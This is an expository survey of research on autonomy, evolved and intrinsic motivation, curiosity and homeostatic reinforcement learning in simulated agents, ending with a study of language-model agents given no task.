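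Albantakis also found that agents in the harder conditions held about 1 bit of information that their four most recent sensor states did not explain. This counts as autonomy under one common measure. But the bit was probably a memory of which symbol meant left, which the agent had picked up from its surroundings earlier in the trial. Including earlier sensor states in the measure would make the information seem external again. Albantakis argues that memory should still be given some weight, because it frees an agent from reacting only to what it currently senses.

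Another problem is that "from within" has a clear meaning only once someone has decided where the agent ends. Juel and colleagues simply treated the eight nodes as the agent. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) argues that some evolved animats are too loosely connected to count as causal entities separate from their environment, even though they appear to pursue goals. On this view, the goals we see in them reflect how we interpret their behaviour.

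### Applying causal analysis to larger networks

The full analysis needs a table of what the controller would do from every possible state. Eight binary nodes have 256 states, but 30 have more than a billion. The two-light robot had only ten neurons, but their firing rates varied continuously, so a researcher would first have to divide the rates into a limited number of levels. In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) note that even identifying actual causes under another standard definition is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every large case. They developed approximate methods that also work for systems that involve chance or have variables with more than two values.

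Exact methods have also made some progress. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. Roughly, a set of facts is an actual cause if changing them would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other facts held fixed, and if no smaller part of the set meets this condition. The paper's program found all the smallest causes of a neural network's prediction among up to 28 linked yes-or-no variables, within a three-minute limit per case. It saves time by ruling out whole groups of possibilities at once.

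But those variables are features of the input, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses. The method can identify which of them led a network to classify the applicant as high risk, but it doesn't compare the influence of the input with that of the network's internal state. Researchers could extend the method by treating an agent's memory as part of its input at each step. The program could then determine whether changing the memory would have changed the action. This would be practical only if a few yes-or-no variables could represent the memory.

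Other researchers have measured how strongly the parts of larger trained networks act together. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) claims that one such measure, causal emergence, aligns with and predicts the final reward of reinforcement learning agents. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) reports that, in the agents it studied, a related measure of integration came largely from the network's recurrent design, in which activity feeds back into itself, and that learning lowered that measure. A high value may therefore reflect the programmer's choice of network more than what the agent learned. These measures also describe a network's activity in general, so they don't identify what caused a particular action.

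Iizuka and Di Paolo's test of commitment is easier to apply to large networks because it doesn't require a table of every state. The number of restarts depends on how many variations in the surroundings the experimenter tries, not on the size of the network. Changing the agent's memory while keeping its surroundings fixed would similarly test the influence of its internal state.

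## Evolution that shapes what agents want

Researchers picked the targets for the evolved robots in the previous section. Evolution can also work less directly, by shaping what an agent finds rewarding and leaving the agent to learn how to get it. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, nature defines no reward function for animals, so evolution must have produced some kind of built-in preferences.

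Those preferences might cover only food, water and safety. Homeostatic theories of motivation derive reward from an animal's need to keep its essential variables within bounds, although *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that they don't explain where the bounds came from and leave that to evolution. An agent with only such motives would have no reason to do anything once it was fed and safe. If selection can produce motives beyond these, it gives agents a reason to use their slack.

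### Hunger and mating in a row of cells

*Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, 2001) describes a simulated world of 900 cells in a row, where patches of grass appeared at random. An agent saw only its own cell and the two beside it. At each step it rested, moved one cell, jumped several cells, ate or tried to mate, and it died when its energy ran out. The researchers did not score agents' fitness. An agent left descendants if it lived long enough to mate, and each child's controller mixed its parents' connection weights, with small mutations.

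Resting uses 1 unit of energy, eating uses 2, moving uses 4, and jumping or trying to mate uses 20. A patch of grass supplies 200 units. Each child receives 1,000 units from its parents, or five patches' worth. Mating therefore only reduces an agent's energy, and no agent needs to mate to survive.

In one series of runs, the agents had two internal signals, which Burtsev and colleagues call motivations. The signals depend on the agent's energy R:

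M_E = max((R₀ − R)/R₀, 0)

M_R = min(R/R₁, 1)

M_E is the motivation to find food and M_R is the motivation to mate. R₀ is 10,000 units and R₁ is 5,000. An agent with 2,500 units therefore has a food motivation of 0.75 and a mating motivation of 0.5. With 8,000 units, they are 0.2 and 1. In the other series, the researchers suppressed both signals.

The researchers built in much of the behaviour. Every agent started with instincts to eat grass in its own cell, move towards grass in the next cell, try to mate with any neighbour, and jump away if it had neighbours on both sides. They also wrote the formulas for the motivations. But the connections from the motivations to the actions started at zero, so a motivation such as hunger could affect what an agent did only if evolution changed those connections.

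In both series, agents evolved a rule to rest when they saw nothing nearby. Agents with motivations also evolved a second level of control over their instincts. They stopped trying to mate and only ate or rested when their energy was low, and mostly looked for mates when it was high. With very little grass, both kinds of population died out. With ten times as much, only the population with motivations survived. With a hundred times as much, both survived, but the one with motivations grew larger.

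Selection produced agents that used spare energy on mating, which they didn't need for survival, and stopped when energy ran low. Mating contributes directly to fitness, however, which weakens this as evidence of a motive beyond immediate need. Both motivations are also functions of energy, and the agents without them had no other way to sense their energy level, so the experiment may mainly show that sensing it is useful.

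Pichler and Cañamero (2008), in *Evolving Morphological and Behavioral Diversity Without Predefined Behavior Primitives*, let evolution shape even the decision to reproduce. One output of each agent's controller moved energy from its body into a reproductive store, and the agent copied itself when the store was full. This put the agent at risk, because it could no longer use that energy and the copy competed with it for food. Even so, self-sustaining populations formed in 76 of 85 runs. One common type, the drifters, had short lives but formed larger populations than any other. Selection can therefore favour acts that shorten an agent's life if they leave it more descendants.

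### The reward that makes the fittest learner

It is harder to see why selection would favour play or exploration, which produce neither food nor offspring at the time. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, approached this by separating fitness, which scores an agent's whole lifetime, from the reward it learns from along the way. They define the optimal reward function as

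r* = argmax_r E_e E_h [F(h)]

Here e is an environment the agent might be born into, h is the history of what it observes and does there while learning from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is an average. To find r*, we would give a learner one reward function, let it live in many environments, and average its fitness. We would then repeat this for every other reward function and keep the one with the highest average.

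The obvious candidate is a reward for fitness itself. If fitness is the amount of food eaten, the agent gets a reward whenever it eats. The optimal reward function does at least as well as this one, because it is chosen from a set that includes it. It can do better if the learner has limitations, such as a short life or a poor view of its surroundings. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple reward for fitness would lead to the best behaviour if the learner had enough time and could properly represent an unchanging world. An extra reward for play is therefore useful only if it helps a learner with limitations.

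### Boxes with no food in them

To test this, Singh and colleagues built a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Two boxes stood in two of the four corners. Their positions differed between lifetimes but stayed fixed within each one. The agent could move in four directions, open a box or eat. After the agent opened a box, it was half-open for one step. The box then opened fully and any food in it escaped, so the agent had to eat on the step right after opening it. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

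In one condition, closed boxes contained food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. Nothing an agent did during that first half could increase its fitness at the time.

The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that updates the estimated value of an action after each step. Its reward could depend on whether it had just eaten and on the state of the two boxes, but not on where it was. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions of this kind and compared the best one with the best one that rewarded only eating.

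| State of the agent and boxes | Food from the start: best reward | Food from the start: best reward for eating alone | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
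| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food was available from the start, the best reward function gave the agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, even if it didn't eat. When food came late, it gave −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 for any other step spent hungry. Adding 0.05 to every reward would leave the best behaviour unchanged, because only the differences between rewards matter. An ordinary hungry step would then be worth 0, opening a box 0.04, and eating 0.35 or 0.55. Opening a box was therefore the most rewarding thing an agent could do until food arrived.

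An agent rewarded only for eating received a reward of −0.01 at every step of the first half of its lifetime, whatever it did, so it had no reason to learn where the boxes were or how to get to them. The agent with the best reward function spent that time running between the boxes and opening them. When food appeared at step 10,000, it already knew the way and only had to start eating, and it ate more over its whole lifetime than the first agent.

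This explains why opening boxes became rewarding before it could provide food. In every lifetime, an agent eventually had to open boxes to eat, so a reward function that stayed the same across lifetimes could reward opening them. It couldn't include the boxes' positions, which changed from one lifetime to the next, so each agent had to learn those. The reward for opening boxes made it learn the positions early.

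The size of the reward also mattered. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents ate less because they didn't stop to eat after opening a box. The negative rewards probably also helped by encouraging agents to try new actions. An agent that expects −0.05 on every future step, with each step counting 1% less than the one before, estimates a total of −5. Its estimates for actions it has never tried start near zero, so those actions look better.

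Opening an empty box is the clearest example so far of an act that is useless when the agent performs it but useful over a lifetime. It is a less clear example of evolution, because the researchers searched through a list of reward functions, with no population or mutation. The experiment therefore shows what selection would favour, but not that evolution would find it. The researchers also included the state of the boxes in the reward so that it could encourage play. The agents couldn't starve, so all their actions were optional. In the first half, they lost nothing by running around opening boxes, because there was no food to miss.

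### A taste for novelty and a taste for movement

A second experiment by Singh and colleagues used a more general motive. A bird lived in a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors, and a worm lay at the end of one. The bird couldn't see the worm until it got there. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned its route using a learned model of the world, but the model didn't record which corridors the bird had just checked.

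The bird earned reward for eating and for taking an action it hadn't taken recently in its current position. The second part was 1 − 1/c if the bird had last taken that action there c steps ago, so repeating an action after 2 steps earned 0.5 and after 10 steps earned 0.9. The search set the weight of each part.

When only eating was rewarded, the bird usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward function, which gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989, the bird ate about 409. Most of its reward could therefore come from doing things it hadn't done lately, though only eating counted towards its fitness. Unlike opening the empty boxes, seeking novelty helped the agent get food throughout its life, because there was always another worm to find.

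Neither experiment included death. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulated prey and predators that starved if they ran out of energy and reproduced more often when they had plenty. Each newborn had an untrained neural network and had to learn how to behave, but it inherited four reward weights, for eating, using its motors, seeing prey and seeing predators. The weights started near zero and mutated from parent to child. Each of the five runs lasted roughly 500 prey generations.

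The prey consistently evolved a positive reward for using their motors, even though this used up energy. A prey animal with a full energy store would get this reward for moving whether or not it found food. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that constant movement or exploration gave prey an advantage, which is plausible because food appeared in random places. Predators evolved a positive reward for movement in some runs and a negative one in others, possibly because hunting was difficult and they needed to save energy.

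Compared with the boxes, this is better evidence that a taste for activity can evolve where wasting energy can kill. We can't tell from it which movements were optional, because the researchers didn't stop well-fed prey from moving to see whether they died sooner.

In two of the five runs, most of the prey also evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, along with a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya hypothesize that living in groups made it less necessary for each animal to avoid predators. That might explain why the prey lost their fear, but it doesn't explain why they would be attracted to predators. The attraction could have had some hidden benefit or come from drift.

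### Coins in a population that updates its rewards

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested what happens to a reward for something useless. His simulated animals, called Ents, ate plants, reproduced and lived for up to 200 seconds. They received a reward of 0.3 for each unit of food they ate, 1 for producing offspring and 0.3 for picking up a coin. They also received a penalty for pain, including early death. The coins were of no use to the Ents, and collecting them took time and a little energy.

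Each Ent inherited these reward values from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each kind it would have collected by a given age. When an Ent became a mother, Bailey's algorithm compared what she had collected with what she had expected. If she had collected more coin reward than expected, her child inherited a slightly higher reward for coins and a higher expectation. If she had collected less, both went down. The penalty for pain was the only reward value that stayed fixed.

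Evolution can remove a harmful reward because Ents that waste time on coins have fewer children. Mothers therefore pass on increases in the coin reward less often than decreases.

Populations of Ents with fixed behaviour survived at a constant supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds. At 50 or more, they always died out because they spent too much time collecting coins. In the main experiment, Bailey started at 10 coins every 10 seconds and increased the supply steadily throughout runs that could last 20,000 seconds. After 10,000 seconds, the supply had reached 107 in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. He varied what could change in response to the rising supply.

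| What could change | Populations surviving, slower increase | Populations surviving, faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Body traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and body traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and body traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone delayed the collapse from about 6,200 seconds to about 10,000 in the slower version, but didn't prevent it. Bailey notes that the Ents could have earned more in the long run under the old rewards by collecting fewer coins and living longer. Their populations collapsed before they learned this. When the rewards could change, the value of a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations.

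We can't tell from the table whether ordinary evolution would have removed the taste for coins. Mutation changed body traits such as size and lifespan, but rewards changed only through the mothers' experience. All the Ents also shared one policy, which learned from all of them at once. An Ent with a high inherited reward for coins therefore behaved just as its neighbour would have in the same situation. Its reward influenced the behaviour of every Ent, not just its own. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, by contrast, each animal learned from its own rewards.

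### Rewards that outlast their use

The reward for coins didn't quite disappear. Ents still picked up nearby coins, but no longer gave up food or a chance to reproduce for them. In the slower version with changing bodies, ents became smaller and shorter-lived, and their numbers grew so much that they eventually collected nearly all the coins without dying out. Collecting coins was useless, but it had become widespread again even though each coin was worth very little to them.

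Bailey added this reward himself and it was never useful, so strictly speaking it hadn't outlived its usefulness. His experiment with "vitamins", coins that gave an Ent energy and made it more likely to reproduce, comes closer. The reward for collecting vitamins rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 populations, and the Ents came to depend on them. The reward for eating fell to about 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, but it didn't reach zero. The Ents may still have needed some ordinary food, so this isn't a clear case either.

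The reward functions in the box experiment didn't change with age, so an agent got the same reward for opening a box whether or not it still had anything to learn. Selection might favor a motive that fades with age, as the bumblebees' interest in balls did. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evolutionary search to set how the balance between intrinsic and outside rewards shifts as artificial agents train.

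### If the benefit never comes

In the box experiment, selection favoured a taste for opening boxes because it helped agents on average, though it needn't help every agent. Suppose such a taste makes an agent miss 10 meals over its life, but provides 100 extra meals in the one lifetime out of five when boxes contain food. The average gain is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 meals, so selection favours the taste even though four agents out of five lose by it. If boxes contain food in only one lifetime out of twenty, the average is a loss of 5 meals and selection works against the taste.

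To find out whether a taste depends on its delayed benefit, an experimenter could run the same evolution in a world where the benefit never arrives. The agents would need another source of food, such as berry bushes, because if the boxes were simply left empty for life, every agent would have a fitness of zero and the winner among the 54,000 reward functions would be arbitrary. Opening a box should also take time the agents could have spent eating berries.

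If agents evolve to open boxes only because doing so leads to food, they should not evolve to open them here. If a taste for opening boxes still appears consistently across runs, it is probably a by-product of something useful. For example, a general taste for novelty, like the bird's, might lead agents to new bushes and also to empty boxes. If the taste for opening boxes appears only in an occasional run, drift is a more likely explanation.

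Singh and colleagues didn't include a condition like this, since food eventually appeared in both of theirs. The nearest test is another of Bailey's experiments. He trained Ents in a world without coins, set their reward for coins close to zero, and then introduced either coins or vitamins in increasing numbers. With useless coins, the reward and the rate of collection stayed near zero for the full 20,000 seconds. With vitamins, the reward began to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached its maximum at about 15,000. The vitamin result shows that the Ents' reward for coins could also have risen if coins had helped them.

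This suggests that a useless taste doesn't arise easily, at least with Bailey's method of updating rewards. But vitamins help at once, so the experiment doesn't test a delayed benefit. It also appears to include only one run for each kind of object, which isn't enough to rule out drift.

The comparison with vitamins matters because a useful motive can also fail to evolve. In another of Kanagawa and Doya's experiments, fixed pits replaced the predators. An agent lost 10 units of energy when it fell into a pit, and prey typically needed to maintain 10 to 20 units to survive, yet the agents did not evolve a fear of pits. An experimenter who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that avoiding pits had no benefit.

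An experimenter can also check for the opposite mistake, seeing play where an agent is meeting a need. Early in Bailey's work, a sign error made moving backwards give Ents energy instead of using it. They quickly learned to run backwards in tight circles as fast as they could. Blocking this behaviour would have revealed that they were feeding themselves, though it might have looked like play.

The first half of the delayed-food condition already shows how a single agent behaves without the benefit. An agent whose life ended at step 9,999 would have spent it opening boxes and never eaten. Nothing in its experience connected the boxes with food, so it can't have opened them because it expected a meal. It opened them because its inherited reward favored doing so. The act was therefore optional and, in a limited sense, done for its own sake, though it was still rewarded. Whether the agent could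 have acted against this inherited taste is a separate question. An experimenter could start to answer it by adding a small penalty for opening boxes, then raising it within one lifetime to see whether the agent stops.

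## Learning agents with no task reward

The agents in the box experiment opened empty boxes because a search over reward functions had favoured opening them. Engineers often write such a motive by hand instead, and can then remove the outside task to see what the agent does.

If they put nothing in the task's place, every action earns zero. All actions tie, the learning algorithm has nothing to prefer, and the agent keeps acting more or less as its random starting point and its tie-breaking rule dictate. To get more than this, researchers add an intrinsic reward, which the program computes from the agent's own experience. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward as

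r = r_e + β r_i

Here r_e is the outside reward, r_i is the intrinsic reward and β is a weight. Without a task, r_e is always zero, so only the intrinsic reward can shape what the agent learns.

### Three rewards for exploring

The first common choice is prediction error. The agent trains a model f to predict what it will observe next, and it earns more when the prediction is worse. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this version:

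r_i = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the action, and φ turns an observation, such as a video-game image, into a list of features.

Another choice is learning progress, which pays for improvement in the model:

r_i = (error before the model's last update) − (error now)

Hou and colleagues compare the logarithms of the errors and train a second network to estimate the earlier one.

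Novelty rewards depend on N, the number of times the agent has seen the current state. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) uses r_i = 1/√N for one set of agents and resets N at the start of each run.

Suppose a forager pushes a pebble that always rolls 8 cm. The forager's model first predicts 0 cm, and each push halves the prediction error.

| Push | Predicted distance (cm) | Prediction error (squared) | Learning progress (fall in squared error) | Novelty |
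|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 64 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 48 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

If the agent expects a prediction-error reward of 2 from another object, it should leave the pebble after the third push, because the fourth would earn only 1. The novelty reward falls more slowly, and it falls whether or not the agent has learned anything.

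Suppose the forager finds a beetle that either stays still or runs 8 cm when touched, at random. The best prediction is 4 cm, which is always wrong by 4 cm, so the prediction-error reward stays at 16 however often the agent touches the beetle. Learning progress falls to zero once the prediction settles at 4 cm.

Hou and colleagues ran a similar comparison with images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Their learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps, while a method designed to subtract the noise took about 400. A reward for images unlike earlier ones stayed higher for the random digits.

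### Games without a score

Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robotics tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. The agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended. The researchers removed the end-of-game signal because an agent can learn too much about the task from it. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough for an agent to get a high score.

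The curious agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program computed φ. An agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. when more copies of the game ran in parallel. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict and which therefore gave them little reward. Staying alive led to more unpredictable experience. The entropy-seeking agents described earlier similarly avoided death without any reward for survival.

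Burda and colleagues suggest that the scores are high because game designers guide players with a steady supply of new things, so an agent that seeks unpredictable events will often score points. In some games, however, curious agents did worse than random play.

### The unpredictable screen

An agent that earns reward for prediction errors should in theory be drawn to a television showing random noise. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 version of curiosity, and the first proposed solution was to reward errors that shrink over time.

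Burda and colleagues tested the idea literally, in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while those with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. The curious agents learned far more slowly, but some still learned to reach the reward consistently when trained for long enough.

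In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries a television and can watch it at any time. Watching earned the highest intrinsic rewards, but the same kind of learner without an intrinsic reward did not get stuck watching. This suggests that the intrinsic reward itself makes the television attractive.

Hou and colleagues built a maze in which choosing to stay idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. An agent that kept idling to see the photographs would look as if it were resting. Their learning-progress agent visited 1,340 of the maze's 2,176 possible states, more than any other method. In another test, where the agent drives a car in a valley, random observations reduced the share of states it visited by 12%, compared with 33% to 86% for the other methods. But without the random observations, four of the six other methods explored more than it did.

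### Exploration with no bonus in the code

In single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), the programmer gives the agent one target state, such as a spot in a maze, but no reward, demonstrations, intermediate goals or bonus for visiting new places. The agent still explores effectively. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*.

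The agent has a critic and an actor. The critic represents each state s as a vector ψ(s) and each pair of a state and an action as a vector φ(s,a), all of length 1. The dot product of two vectors measures their similarity, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training makes φ(s,a) more similar to the vectors of states that followed that action and less similar to those of other states. The actor favours actions for which φ(s,a)ᵀψ(g) is high, where g is the goal. An entropy term keeps its actions varied but doesn't direct it to new places.

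Suppose training makes φ(s,a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. The actor's score for an action is then the average similarity between those states and the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the actor maximises the total of an implicit reward, with later steps counting less:

r(s) = ψ(s)ᵀψ(g)

Nobody wrote this reward into the program. It follows from what the critic and the actor learn to do.

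The implicit reward leads to exploration because the critic keeps changing it. At the start, all the lists are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. The component they share doesn't help the critic learn which states follow which, and it leaves less of each list to distinguish one state from another. If a list of length 1 has a component of 0.9 in the direction of the goal, the rest has a length of only √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. Training therefore removes the shared component from the lists for states the agent visits. In a simplified setting with a fixed representation of the goal, Bastankhah and colleagues proved that the visited states' similarity to the goal falls to zero. Unvisited states still resemble the goal, so the agent heads for them. Once it finds the goal, states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent starts repeating that path.

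To test whether similarity drives the behaviour, the researchers changed it directly. In a four-room maze, they made the representation of one patch of floor match the goal's. The agent visited the patch far more often, and frequently detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found other routes. They also gave an agent an imaginary goal that matched no place in the maze. The agent moved from room to room, and the rooms it had visited earliest lost their similarity first.

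A simple version that stored the lists in a table, without neural networks, also explored well. A version that stored a separate similarity score for each pair of states needed about 100 times as much data, which supports the explanation based on limited space.

The training objective favoured the detour through the patch, even though the patch offered nothing and the program contained no reward for going there. An observer might therefore mistake the detour for a whim. To show that an action is unrewarded, the experimenter has to examine everything the training optimises, not just the reward function, then change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Bastankhah and colleagues studied only goal-reaching tasks, so it is unclear how often apparently unmotivated exploration has a cause like this.

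### Agents that keep themselves in range

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts curiosity with rewards based on an agent's internal condition, which still guide behaviour when nothing around it is new. This approach is called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent's drive as its distance from an ideal internal state:

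d(H) = (Σ_i |h_i* − h_i|^m)^(1/n)

Here h_i is the level of an internal variable such as energy or water, h_i* is its ideal level (the set point), and m and n control the shape of the function. The reward for an action is the fall in drive it produces.

Suppose a forager has a set point of 10 units of energy, and m and n are both 1. If it eats 3 units when it has 4, its drive falls from 6 to 3 and its reward is 3. If it eats 3 units when it has 10, its drive rises from 0 to 3 and its reward is −3. So it stops when it is full, unlike the forager whose reward was food. But it is still rewarded for eating more than it needs to survive. With 7 units stored, it may be in no danger, so eating is optional, but eating 3 more would still give it a reward of 3.

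Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that the original theory assumed the internal state stays fixed when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. In their version, the internal state drifts constantly and extreme fatigue forces the agent to rest. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, distinguish muscle fatigue from lack of sleep. Rest therefore meets a need in these agents, like the enforced resting time of primates, and isn't an optional use of spare time.

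Other behaviour that looks optional may serve a need. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that learns that a bell predicts cold. It starts shivering when the bell rings, although its temperature is still normal. Similarly, an agent that has found water may keep exploring because it also needs food.

In Metoyer's experiments, agents that could satisfy their needs at will rarely learned their task. Each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides a reward for this task, it had three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 agents with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

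The agents with the reset kept their needs low, but they neither rested nor explored systematically. Their actions were almost random, with a typical entropy of 1.84 to 1.94 in natural-log units (the maximum for seven actions is 1.95). Solving the task would have given them about twice as much reward, and Metoyer concludes that the learning algorithm failed to learn it, so their behavior is not good evidence of how contented agents naturally act. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, all 20 agents tested learned the task.

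When needs grew quickly, many agents without the reset kept picking up the key and dropping it. None of 20 agents did this at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Each pick-up relieved a need, so this was not play, though it could look like it. The habit also depended on details of the set-up, since it died out during training in a second task and never appeared in the first task when Metoyer turned off a step that rescales the learning signal.

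### Why a standard learner has no reason to rest

Like the jittering agents described earlier, a standard reinforcement learner saves no energy by standing still. Rest also lets an animal avoid injury and think about what to do next. But a standard learner can't get hurt unless the programmer adds injury to the simulation, and it usually gets no extra computing from standing still.

Constant movement therefore doesn't show that such an agent prefers to be busy. Its jitters don't show that it is stupid either, because wasted movements may do it no harm. The argument is weaker for an agent whose network carries information from one step to the next, since it could in principle use an idle step to work out its next move.

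### Whether a bonus makes exploring compulsory

A critic might say that exploring is not optional for a curious agent, because the programmer rewards it for exploring and training pushes it towards whatever brings the most reward. On this view, it explores for the same reason that the food-maximising forager keeps eating.

One reply is that animals have built-in curiosity too. Burda and colleagues note that babies seem to explore without a goal and learn skills that are useful later. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. People don't choose to be curious, so if a built-in motive made exploring compulsory, it would also be compulsory for a child who turns over a stone out of curiosity.

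This reply is right that a built-in motive doesn't make each act it prompts necessary for survival. But the comparison with animals doesn't show that a curious forager chose to turn over its stone, since it may be that neither the child nor the forager has a choice.

A child's curiosity competes with hunger, fear and tiredness, whereas an agent trained only on curiosity has no other motive that could outweigh it. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) is closer to the child, because its designers treated curiosity as a need alongside hunger and thirst. It follows a fixed rule of acting on whichever need is furthest from its set point, so it plays when that need is curiosity and eats when it is hunger. This is a very simple way to compare needs, and the robot can't decide to finish its game before eating.

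In Metoyer's experiments, agents could take a reset action that carried a penalty. As the penalty rose from 0 to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the typical share of steps that agents used to reset fell from 6.1% to 4.3%, 1.0% and zero. However, Metoyer trained separate agents at each penalty, so the result shows that training responds to the penalty, but not that a trained agent can hold back when the penalty changes. Raising the penalty within one lifetime, as suggested for the box-opening agents, would give better evidence of control.

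### Switching the bonus off

A direct test would be to train an agent with a curiosity bonus, remove the bonus and track what the agent does next. The comparisons by Burda and colleagues, by Metoyer and in *Beyond Surprise* don't do this, because their agents without a bonus never had one. The nearest case is a reward that fades by itself. When Hou and colleagues' agent played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, its learning-progress reward gradually declined, then spiked when the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps. But the game's own reward was also present, so this doesn't show what the agent would do with no reward.

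Such a test would also be easy to misread. In most of these programs, the reward affects the policy only through learning, so if the experimenter stops the learning and then removes the bonus, the agent will explore exactly as before. If learning continues but every action earns zero, the reward still doesn't favour stopping, and exploration may persist or drift towards randomness. Adding a small penalty for movement would make stopping the better option.

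Homeostatic agents allow a cleaner experiment. Metoyer's agents have policies that take their current needs as an input, so an experimenter could stop a trained agent's learning and hold all its needs at zero. Any change in its behaviour would then come from the change in its needs, not from further training.

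## Language-model agents given no task

Developers usually train a language model and then fix its weights, the numbers that determine its output, before anyone uses it in an agent, so nothing the agent does earns a reward. With no task, the agent keeps whatever habits the model acquired in training, much as a curiosity-trained agent keeps exploring after its learning stops.

A language model produces text in response to text, so an experimenter who wants to see what an agent does without a task still has to write a message telling it that it has none. A program usually has to prompt the agent again when it stops. The agent's behavior may therefore depend on the wording of these messages as well as on the model.

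### Eighteen runs of ten cycles

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, with no task. At the end of a cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the program immediately started the next cycle with that note and the earlier history. The agent could save and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. It had no world to explore and couldn't run code, so it could do little except write.

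Szeider told the agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. But he also described each one as "designed for continuous exploration", told it that it had to choose what to explore, and added "Enjoy!" An agent that follows instructions would have had some reason not to sit idle.

The runs fell into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. For example, an agent running o3 studied how ants find short routes by laying scent trails, and proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reading the code.

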